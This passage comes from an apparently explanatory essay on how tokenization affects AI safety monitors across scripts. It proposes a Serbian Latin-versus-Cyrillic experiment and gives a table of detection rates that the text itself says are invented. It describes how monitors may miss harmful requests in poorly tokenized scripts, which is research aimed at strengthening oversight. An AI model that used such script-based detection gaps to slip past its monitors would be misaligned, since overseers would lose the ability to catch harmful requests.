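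Fine-tuning Laya gives stronger evidence. The multilingual version labelled 77.3% of the messages correctly as released and 96.6% after the best fine-tuning, which did not change its tokenizer. Its tokens had evidently preserved enough information for the task, and the model had lacked suitable training examples. No message exceeded the input window, so truncation played no part. But a message about a refund is easy to recognize from a word or two, and language models generated all the messages. Distinguishing a dangerous request from a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary might depend much more on how well the classifier processes each word.

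### A test on one monitor

None of these studies retrained a safety monitor with different tokenizers and tested it on the same prompts in two scripts. Serbian would suit such an experiment because it can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic. Researchers could build one tokenizer mostly from Latin-script text, so that it splits Cyrillic into letters or bytes, and another from equal amounts of Latin and Cyrillic text. They would then train two copies of a small language model, one with each tokenizer, on the same text, with equal amounts of Serbian in each alphabet, and fine-tune both as safety monitors on the same labelled examples.

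Suppose the guards had these detection rates when each flagged 1% of harmless prompts in each alphabet. The numbers are invented.

| Tokenizer | Latin | Cyrillic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built mostly from Latin text | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Built from both alphabets | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The language, the requests and the amount of Serbian text are the same throughout, so the tokenizer would be what reduced the gap from 20 points to 5. If the gap stayed at 20 with both tokenizers, splitting would not be the cause. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times, since a difference of a few points can come from chance. They would also need to compare the models once with equal amounts of text and once with equal numbers of tokens, because a model whose tokenizer splits text heavily is trained on less text for the same number of tokens.

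Researchers could use the same pair of models to test a probe and a logit-level monitor. Reporting each monitor's AUROC and its error rates at a threshold shared by both alphabets would help distinguish a loss of information from a shift in scores. The harmless prompts should include hard negatives written by Serbian speakers, because with easy negatives a monitor can seem to work even in a badly split script, as Balani and Panda's probes did in Amharic.
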